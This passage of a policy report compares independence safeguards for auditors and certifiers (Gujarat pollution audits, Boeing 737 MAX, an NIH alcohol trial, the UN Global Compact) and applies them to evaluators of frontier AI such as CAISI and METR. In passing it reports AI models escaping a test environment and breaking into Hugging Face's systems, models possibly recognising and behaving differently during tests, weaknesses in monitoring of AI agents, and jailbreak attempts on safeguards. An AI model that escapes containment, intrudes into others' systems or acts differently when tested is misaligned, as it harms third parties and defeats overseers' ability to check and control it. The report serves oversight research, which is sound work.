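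The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants raised the average for the group under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, but they had good reasons to think those readings were real, including the plants' records of earlier violations.

A parallel experiment raised the number of government inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from punishment. The Belfer Center's count of adverse AI findings suggests a similar weakness, since most of the serious ones drew no specific public response from the company.

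### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some probably wouldn't work alone. For example, if a central pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Without repeat visits, a plant could pay its auditor on the side for a good report.

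There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in the new system declined during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier overnight, so the bonus probably made auditors more honest. But the researchers introduced it for all these auditors at the same time, so they can't exclude another cause. Tentative evidence suggests that repeat visits also helped. After a surprise visit to one of their clients under the old system, auditors reported more accurately on other plants in that group.

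Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the improvement in honesty. Audit firms that worked in both groups had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, but they were more honest only at plants in the new system.

The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that any single reform, such as a central fund, makes evaluators independent. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who repeated the readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors. About 30 per cent of plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year, so even honest auditors couldn't report on them.

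Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. In August 2025 the Indian government issued national rules that also include random assignment. According to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, a government officer's findings override an auditor's when they conflict, and nobody has to publish the audit reports. The rules therefore protect auditors from plants better than from officials, and they give the public no way to check the findings.

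### Boeing's employees and the regulator's certificate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The agency delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. At Boeing, selected employees do certification work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. This arrangement saves the government from hiring thousands of engineers and uses the engineers who know the aircraft best, but it also means they are judging their employer's product.

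The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down automatically, and one faulty sensor could trigger it. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it oversaw. According to Business Jet Traveler, the investigators found cases in which a Boeing employee with delegated duties raised safety concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them to the FAA.

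The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) put more weight on what the FAA didn't know. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models such as the 737, which dated from 1967. The OIG agreed with the committee that Boeing's employees were not independent enough when they did the FAA's work.

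Capture and ignorance need different remedies. Greater distance from Boeing would help an agency that was too friendly with the company, but could leave an agency that understood too little even less informed. The FAA seems to have had both problems. Delegation became dangerous when the agency could no longer judge the work it had handed over. Delegation alone does not explain what went wrong, because the FAA had long delegated work and, as the watchdog acknowledged, had an excellent safety record.

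A passenger who trusted the 737 MAX because the FAA had certified it was relying heavily on Boeing's judgement without knowing it. This is close to borrowed legitimacy, although the FAA had a legal duty to check the aircraft and the power to refuse certification. The certificate was accurate in a narrow sense. Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff replied that two crashes in five months of a compliant aircraft model were evidence that the rules were flawed.

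In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over which company employees do delegated work, set penalties for managers who interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. Two months later the watchdog made 14 further recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The watchdog's website lists two as still open, including one to update the rule on new technology in existing aircraft models. AI developers create a similar problem when they add new abilities to a model and rely partly on tests of its predecessor.

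### The alcohol trial

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for much of the world's medical research. In the 2010s their alcohol institute planned a trial to see whether moderate drinking prevented heart disease. About 7,800 people would have either one drink a day or none for several years. Five large drinks companies pledged most of the roughly $100 million cost. The money was to pass through a separate charity, the Foundation for the NIH, which was supposed to keep the companies away from the science.

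In March 2018 The New York Times reported that officials and scientists had courted the companies years earlier and suggested that the trial could show moderate drinking was safe. An NIH advisory group then found that staff at the alcohol institute had sought industry money, against NIH policy, and had hidden important facts from colleagues. It concluded that the early contacts appeared to have biased the trial towards finding a benefit. The trial was also too small and too short to assess harms such as cancer well. The NIH ended it in June 2018, when about 100 people had enrolled.

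The trial could have misled people even if all its data were accurate. It could easily detect a drop in heart attacks but would probably miss an increase in cancers, so it might have produced a falsely reassuring headline with the NIH's name on it. An AI evaluator that chooses easy questions can mislead people in the same way.

The foundation failed as a safeguard because the companies could refuse to give it money. Anyone who wanted the trial to go ahead therefore had a reason to propose one the companies would like. Gujarat's plants, by contrast, can't withhold their fees even if they dislike an auditor. Anthropic's promise to supply government evaluators with staff and computing power is more like the drinks companies' pledges, because Anthropic can choose whether to give and, presumably, whether to give again.

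There was a respectable argument for accepting the drinks companies' money. Long trials are expensive, the public knew that the industry was paying, and millions of people would have benefited from a reliable answer. The NIH responded mainly by cancelling the trial, which protected its reputation but left the medical question open. It already had a rule against soliciting gifts, but the rule had little effect until a newspaper exposed the violation.

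### The United Nations' name without a test

The UN Global Compact, which began in 2000, comes closest of these cases to pure borrowed legitimacy. Companies that join promise to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. They must report their progress every year, but the UN doesn't verify their conduct. They can still advertise their connection with the UN, which critics call "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag.

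*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) tested the criticism with data on nearly 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members of the UN Global Compact did worse than non-members on the more fundamental and costly aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones.

Companies with bad records may have joined because they had the most to gain from the UN's name, so these results don't prove that joining made companies behave worse. But if they did join for that reason, anyone who relied on the UN's name to judge a company's conduct was misled.

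In *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, Li and Wu (2020) instead compared reports of harmful incidents before and after companies joined the UN Global Compact. Privately owned companies had fewer incidents after joining, but publicly listed companies did not. Membership therefore sometimes accompanied real change, but customers could not tell from the UN's name alone which companies had changed.

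The Compact responded to its critics by expelling thousands of members that failed to report, but a company can still stay by describing its own conduct favourably. The Energy Department's 24 memorandums with AI companies and other organisations include no published promise about safety, so they give readers less to check than Compact membership does.

### When government should do the testing itself

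Private auditors can be honest under the right rules, as Gujarat shows, but a government could also employ the testers itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems to work out when a government should do so. The systems covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All were American except the European system for online platforms.

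An audit can be divided into three stages: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies do much of the work at all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government oversight.

Stein and colleagues turned the comparison into three steps for deciding who should audit. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if a failure could badly harm outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if checking a company's claims is expensive, or if the evidence is sensitive. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that it appoints. The second step is to ask who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do the work. Private auditors have an advantage when there are many similar products to check. The last step is to choose an auditor based on both answers.

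For AI, they therefore recommend that public bodies directly test for critical dangers, especially when testers need to see inside the model or handle sensitive information. Private firms could run standard question-and-answer tests and audit a developer's management, under public supervision. This division could change over time. In fields such as aviation and medicine, public bodies first learned from continued access to information, then wrote clearer standards that let private auditors take over some of the work.

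Direct testing needs many more people than supervision does. The comparison includes rough staffing figures for the American systems, scaled to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year.

| Audit | Public staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
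| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of people to audit AI. The scaled figures are very approximate, particularly for nuclear cybersecurity, where a team of 40 is scaled up to more than 1,000. The AI industry has also grown since 2024. But even a low estimate is far more than CAISI can currently afford. At $200,000 per employee, a staff of 300 would cost $60 million a year, six times the centre's budget.

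The comparison describes how governments divide the work but does not measure which arrangements prevent the most harm. Aviation is one of its main examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA did not understand a critical part of the 737 MAX. A government that takes responsibility for testing AI models without hiring people who understand them could repeat the FAA's mistake, and the government's name would lead people to trust the results more than they should.

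### What carries over to AI

The problem of who chooses and pays the evaluator carries over most directly to AI. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat who needed a plant's business. Some recent AI contracts and laws try to weaken that incentive. Surprise checks on the evaluators could also work, and should be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for another team to test, while smoke from a chimney changes from day to day.

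Pollution auditors also had a stable standard. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and everyone measured them the same way. If an auditor reported 140 and inspectors measured 300 on a repeat visit, the auditor had probably lied or done the job badly. A model's tendency to deceive its users has no comparable unit, and even tests of safeguards depend heavily on the testers' effort and skill. If one team fails after attacking a model for 10 hours and another succeeds after 100, both may have reported honestly. A bonus for agreeing with other testers, like the one in Gujarat, could then punish the team that found the flaw.

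Assigning evaluators at random would also be harder for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. Only a few organisations can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, and they may not be interchangeable. A regulator could still choose at random which results a second team should check.

Both industrial plants and AI models may behave differently during a test. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters that day, so the repeat visits were unannounced. A government tester can't surprise a company before release, because the company has to supply the model, but the tester could later use ordinary accounts to test the public version. Even then, the model might recognise the test from the questions.

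Outcomes are much easier to see in the older fields than in AI. Investigators can recover an aircraft's flight recorders, and the researchers in Gujarat could measure pollution six months after the last audit. When a criminal gets help from an AI model, or a model misleads a user who doesn't notice, perhaps nobody will ever connect the harm to the model. A lack of known disasters is therefore weak evidence that AI evaluators are doing well. It was weak evidence even in aviation, where the 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash.

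Gujarat's dirtiest plants also risked penalties from an honest report. CAISI and AISI can't penalize developers, so making the agencies more independent could improve their reports without changing what developers do.

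## Safeguards for those who test frontier AI

Gujarat's auditors became more honest after researchers changed who chose them, paid them and checked their work. Evaluators of frontier AI also need protection from politicians, departments that promote the industry, and companies that can withhold a model. No AI evaluator has all eight safeguards below. The evidence for them ranges from a field experiment to little more than common sense.

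### Separate funding

An evaluator that needs a developer's money has a reason to soften any finding that might lose it the next contract. It can avoid this by taking money from taxpayers, donors or a pool that no single company controls. CAISI and AISI have public budgets. METR doesn't take funding from frontier developers, according to Curi, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. That is seven times CAISI's annual budget, although METR may spend it over several years.

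Donations can bring back some of the dependence. Transluce, a non-profit lab that tests AI models, received no revenue directly from developers in 2025. But its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. Although the donors attached no conditions, a report that angered Anthropic's staff could put nearly a third of Transluce's income at risk.

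Free computing power creates a similar problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects. Those that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, data or models were at most partially independent. This is partly a result of how the researchers defined independence, since they counted an evaluator as less independent if a provider could cut it off. They also looked at three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models, while Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated data but had no documented part in running the models.

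The evidence for separate funding is fairly good, but Gujarat introduced it together with other changes, so nobody knows how well it works alone.

### Choice of evaluator by someone other than the company

A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one and drop a strict one. No frontier developer has given up this choice. Anthropic selected METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI selected four organisations, and at least one of them, Transluce, needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends.

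The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. This would copy two important features of the Gujarat system. But the fee scheme would be opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad audit could stay out. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest fixing this by making audits a condition of selling to the government. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

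A second proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research and development centres assess models under the classified hacking framework that Executive Order 14409 created. Officials with security clearance would keep the final decision. Universities and non-profits run these centres for the government, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory is one of them. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on developers' money. The proposal protects assessors from companies much better than from the government, because the defence department would designate the assessors even though it buys from developers and has a dispute with Anthropic.

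Having an outsider assign the testers is the best supported of the eight safeguards. The same audit firms in Gujarat reported more honestly at plants that couldn't choose their auditor, though those plants also got the other changes, so assignment may not explain all of the improvement.

### Guaranteed access and time

A developer can weaken a test by giving evaluators only a few days with the model or a restricted version of it. It can also punish evaluators for a harsh report by withholding the next model. Guaranteeing access by contract or law limits both practices.

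The main attempt to solve this problem is to embed outside evaluators in a company, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

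These cases suggest that inside access reveals flaws that outside testing would miss, though nobody sent a second team without such access for comparison. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessment be continuous and that developers grant every request for information unless they can give a specific reason to refuse.

Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is true of every voluntary agreement, and only a law could fully answer the objection.

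### The right to publish without company approval

Two reviews METR published in autumn 2026 show why this right matters. In a report on risks as of July, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was unlikely. In its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was also that such harm was unlikely, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

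Readers would have missed most of this if they had seen only that METR had reviewed the report and agreed the risk was low. The models' limited ability is also a poor reason for lasting confidence, because the next model will probably be more capable.

The second review covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered this more likely too high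 than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Without an outsider who could read the private version and publish, the public would not have known how close to 2 the estimate was.

An evaluator with the right to publish its findings may still be unable to publish the evidence for them. For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings relied heavily on the redacted material. METR (2026) went further with another Anthropic report earlier in the year, when it read the full text and assessed whether the company's reasons for its redactions were sound.

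Companies and evaluators may also negotiate. In May, METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, with a list of the differences. It expected Anthropic to change the report as the updated review anticipated. This could be an honest correction of errors or a quiet compromise, and readers could compare the two versions to judge for themselves.

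These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator with publication rights will criticise a company it depends on for access. They are weaker evidence that publication rights made the criticism possible, because METR also has its own funding.

### What embedded evaluators may do

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Six days after OpenAI's promise, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions.

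Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. METR has six people at the company. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

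A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account.

| The Forum's condition | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with editorial control | No company veto; METR takes no developer funding | Transluce is unpaid and controls its report, but OpenAI approves its staff |
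| Several evaluators with different views | SecureBio and Accenture also take part, with less access | Four organisations, mostly on different subjects |
| Open findings, with narrow and time-limited redactions | Narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; OpenAI may request delays |
| Protection from retaliation | METR has its own funding | Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
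| Access like that of privileged staff | "Employee-like" | "Not comparable" to employee-like access, according to Transluce |

Transluce disclosed the most serious restriction at OpenAI, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so the rule could hide the same kind of danger that led to the programme. The complete findings will go to the board committee but not to the public.

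Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes two terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees, such as a claim that managers ignored a warning, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

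NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

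Goodfire fits the Forum's conditions least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Anthropic's terms are clearly closer than OpenAI's to the Forum's conditions, though mainly for one evaluator. OpenAI's assessors have one valuable protection, since Transluce and Apollo may both tell the public how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less if the refusals are embarrassing.

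### Disclosure of interests and waiting periods

Evaluators may have friends, spouses or future jobs at the companies they assess, or own shares in them. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that its office building hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

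Transluce discloses conflicts of interest, which lets readers discount affected findings. It also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, from evaluating that developer's systems. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction. Moves into the industry are probably more dangerous, because an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to please it now.

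Disclosure often comes too late to help. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should implement its AI law, notes that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Readers can't tell whether either was considering the move while working on the report. There is little evidence that disclosure or waiting periods change findings.

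### Separating promotion from testing

An agency that wants an industry to grow has a reason to avoid bad news about it. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a separate body. In 1996 it removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties. The FAA still misjudged the 737 MAX two decades later, so changing an agency's formal purpose isn't enough. CAISI and AISI both remain inside departments that promote the AI industry. Banning announcements that combine investment deals with safety testing, as a British press release did in February 2025, would be a modest improvement.

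Rules on endorsement are another way to keep an agency's testing separate from a company's marketing. US ethics rules forbid federal employees to use their office, or let others use it, to endorse a product, service or company. Exceptions include documents showing that a product meets an agency's standards. The ban applies to employees, so a company that exaggerates an agency's role doesn't break it.

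NIST's publications often carry a notice that naming a commercial product does not imply that NIST recommends or endorses it. Its regulations for calibration and testing services are much stricter. A result applies only to the item NIST tested, at the time of the test, and customers may not use it in advertising to imply approval or to sell the product. These rules were meant for measuring instruments. Whether they bind AI developers that work with CAISI probably depends on agreements that the public can't read. If the rules did apply, Anthropic probably could not have advertised CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, as it did.

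A law specific to NASA bars anyone from knowingly using its name with a product in a way calculated to suggest an endorsement that does not exist, and companies need permission to use its logo. But companies may still state facts, so Anthropic can truthfully announce that Claude planned a route for a Mars rover, and readers might conclude that NASA considers Claude safe.

A developer can say "We work with the agency" without breaking any of these rules, as long as it is true. It is true whether the agency has found serious flaws, found none, or only signed a memorandum with the developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had worked with the American and British institutes "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". "Validation" could mean that the institutes ran tests or that they confirmed OpenAI's conclusions. OpenAI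 added that it reported on outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left the company to decide what was relevant.

A disclaimer on an agency's website doesn't help people who read only the company's post. A better rule would require any company that names an agency in a safety claim to say what the agency tested and link to its findings, or to state that the agency has published none.

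### Legal protection from political interference

Politicians can dismiss an evaluator's director, change its mission or stop its publications, and all three have reportedly happened at CAISI. The usual protections are a fixed term for the director, a rule against dismissal without good cause, and a duty to publish. Neither CAISI nor AISI has the first two in law.

In the United States, such protection has become harder to create. The Federation of American Scientists expects two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a federal trade commissioner. The Federation therefore wants private auditors to do the testing under government supervision. But the clearinghouse it proposes would be a federal body, and a president who controlled it could decide which auditors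 got work.

Congress could still require CAISI to publish each finished evaluation within, say, 90 days, with a classified annex if necessary. An order to stop publishing would then be illegal, even if the president could dismiss the director. Nobody has tested this safeguard on an AI evaluator. The main argument for it is that governments have easily changed CAISI without it.

### Several evaluators at once

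A second evaluator may catch what the first missed or chose not to report. If two evaluators work independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw, both would miss it only 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But if they use the same methods and make the same assumptions, the second may find almost nothing that the first missed.

The evaluators also have to examine the same thing. Apollo will look for subversion at OpenAI, Transluce will judge the quality of the company's own tests, and METR will study its largest training run. Their subjects overlap a little, but if one evaluator makes a mistake, the others may never notice. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ, which is useful only if at least two have studied the same question.

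For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed four companies. Using one evaluator for several companies makes them easier to compare and could reduce the evaluator's dependence on any one of them. However, each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose about it.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest in making outside checks compulsory. A law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and they cannot avoid it by ending a voluntary agreement. But the law, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires the developer to "retain a third party", so the developer apparently chooses and hires its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's original system. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which requires it to publish a safety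 framework. A company could presumably pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

California has concentrated on the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues explain that under a September 2026 law, organisations can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use designated organisations. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. An earlier California law, SB 53, makes developers disclose how they manage serious risks and gives public bodies ways to verify their claims. Connecticut's pilot is closer to the Gujarat reform in one respect, because the state itself can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its own standards.

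A compulsory audit can still achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois law will be a better test, but it won't produce results before 2028.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Evaluators' salaries are a minor cost. At $200,000 a year each, Apollo's team of six would cost about $400,000 for four months. Companies also lose staff time, and waiting for an assessment could delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a permanent contact person to reduce the burden. Embedded evaluators who already know a company's systems should also need less time with each new model. The Federation of American Scientists replies that its research centres already have government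 contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, because an evaluator that knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Working inside the company reduces this risk because sensitive files don't have to leave the building, but evaluators there may come across secrets unrelated to their work. The company can supervise them closely, though it can then also see which problems they are pursuing.

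Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked at a frontier developer or know people who do. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia, so that a team can combine a few insiders with experts in security or auditing. Large firms could also train more people. Accenture is building an evaluation practice with Anthropic, but the partnership may conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

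Some White House officials and AI executives think that the existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. Critics also object that some evaluators belong to the effective altruism movement. Friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator lenient, while fear of an AI disaster might make it alarmist. METR's two reviews don't clearly show either bias. METR agreed both times that the risk was low, but it also called Anthropic's report far from adequate. Still, an evaluator can reach fair conclusions and share its colleagues' views on which dangers deserve study. The best remedy is to add evaluators from other backgrounds, such as banking supervision, medicine or consumer protection, and give them the same access.

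### The safeguards applied to CAISI and Anthropic

CAISI's June 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5's safeguards are a useful case because Anthropic relied on them openly when it returned the model to the market.

| Safeguard | CAISI's work with Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Separate funding | Mostly: CAISI has a public budget, but Anthropic promised it staff and computing power |
| Choice by someone else | Partly: Anthropic can't choose which public body tests for the US government, but testing is voluntary |
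| Guaranteed access and time | Unknown: the parties have not published their agreement |
| Right to publish | Doubtful: CAISI published no report on these tests, and the government had reportedly told it to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities |
| Disclosure and waiting periods | No published list of interests like the one for AISI's chair |
| Promotion apart from testing | No: CAISI is also the industry's main contact point in government |
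| Legal protection | No: the government can replace the director and change the mission |
| Several evaluators | Partly: AISI tested the safeguards at launch and made progress towards a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic did not report an AISI test of the new classifier |

Only separate funding was mostly in place, and Anthropic's offer of resources weakens even that. The table doesn't show that CAISI's researchers were wrong about the safeguards, since they may have tested them thoroughly and been rightly impressed.

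A new law on CAISI's independence could take years, but the government could let the centre publish its own findings almost immediately. A single page would be enough to state which version of the classifier was tested, how many hours testers spent attacking it, how many attempts succeeded and which dangers the testers did not examine. Anthropic could then link to that page instead of describing the researchers' opinion.
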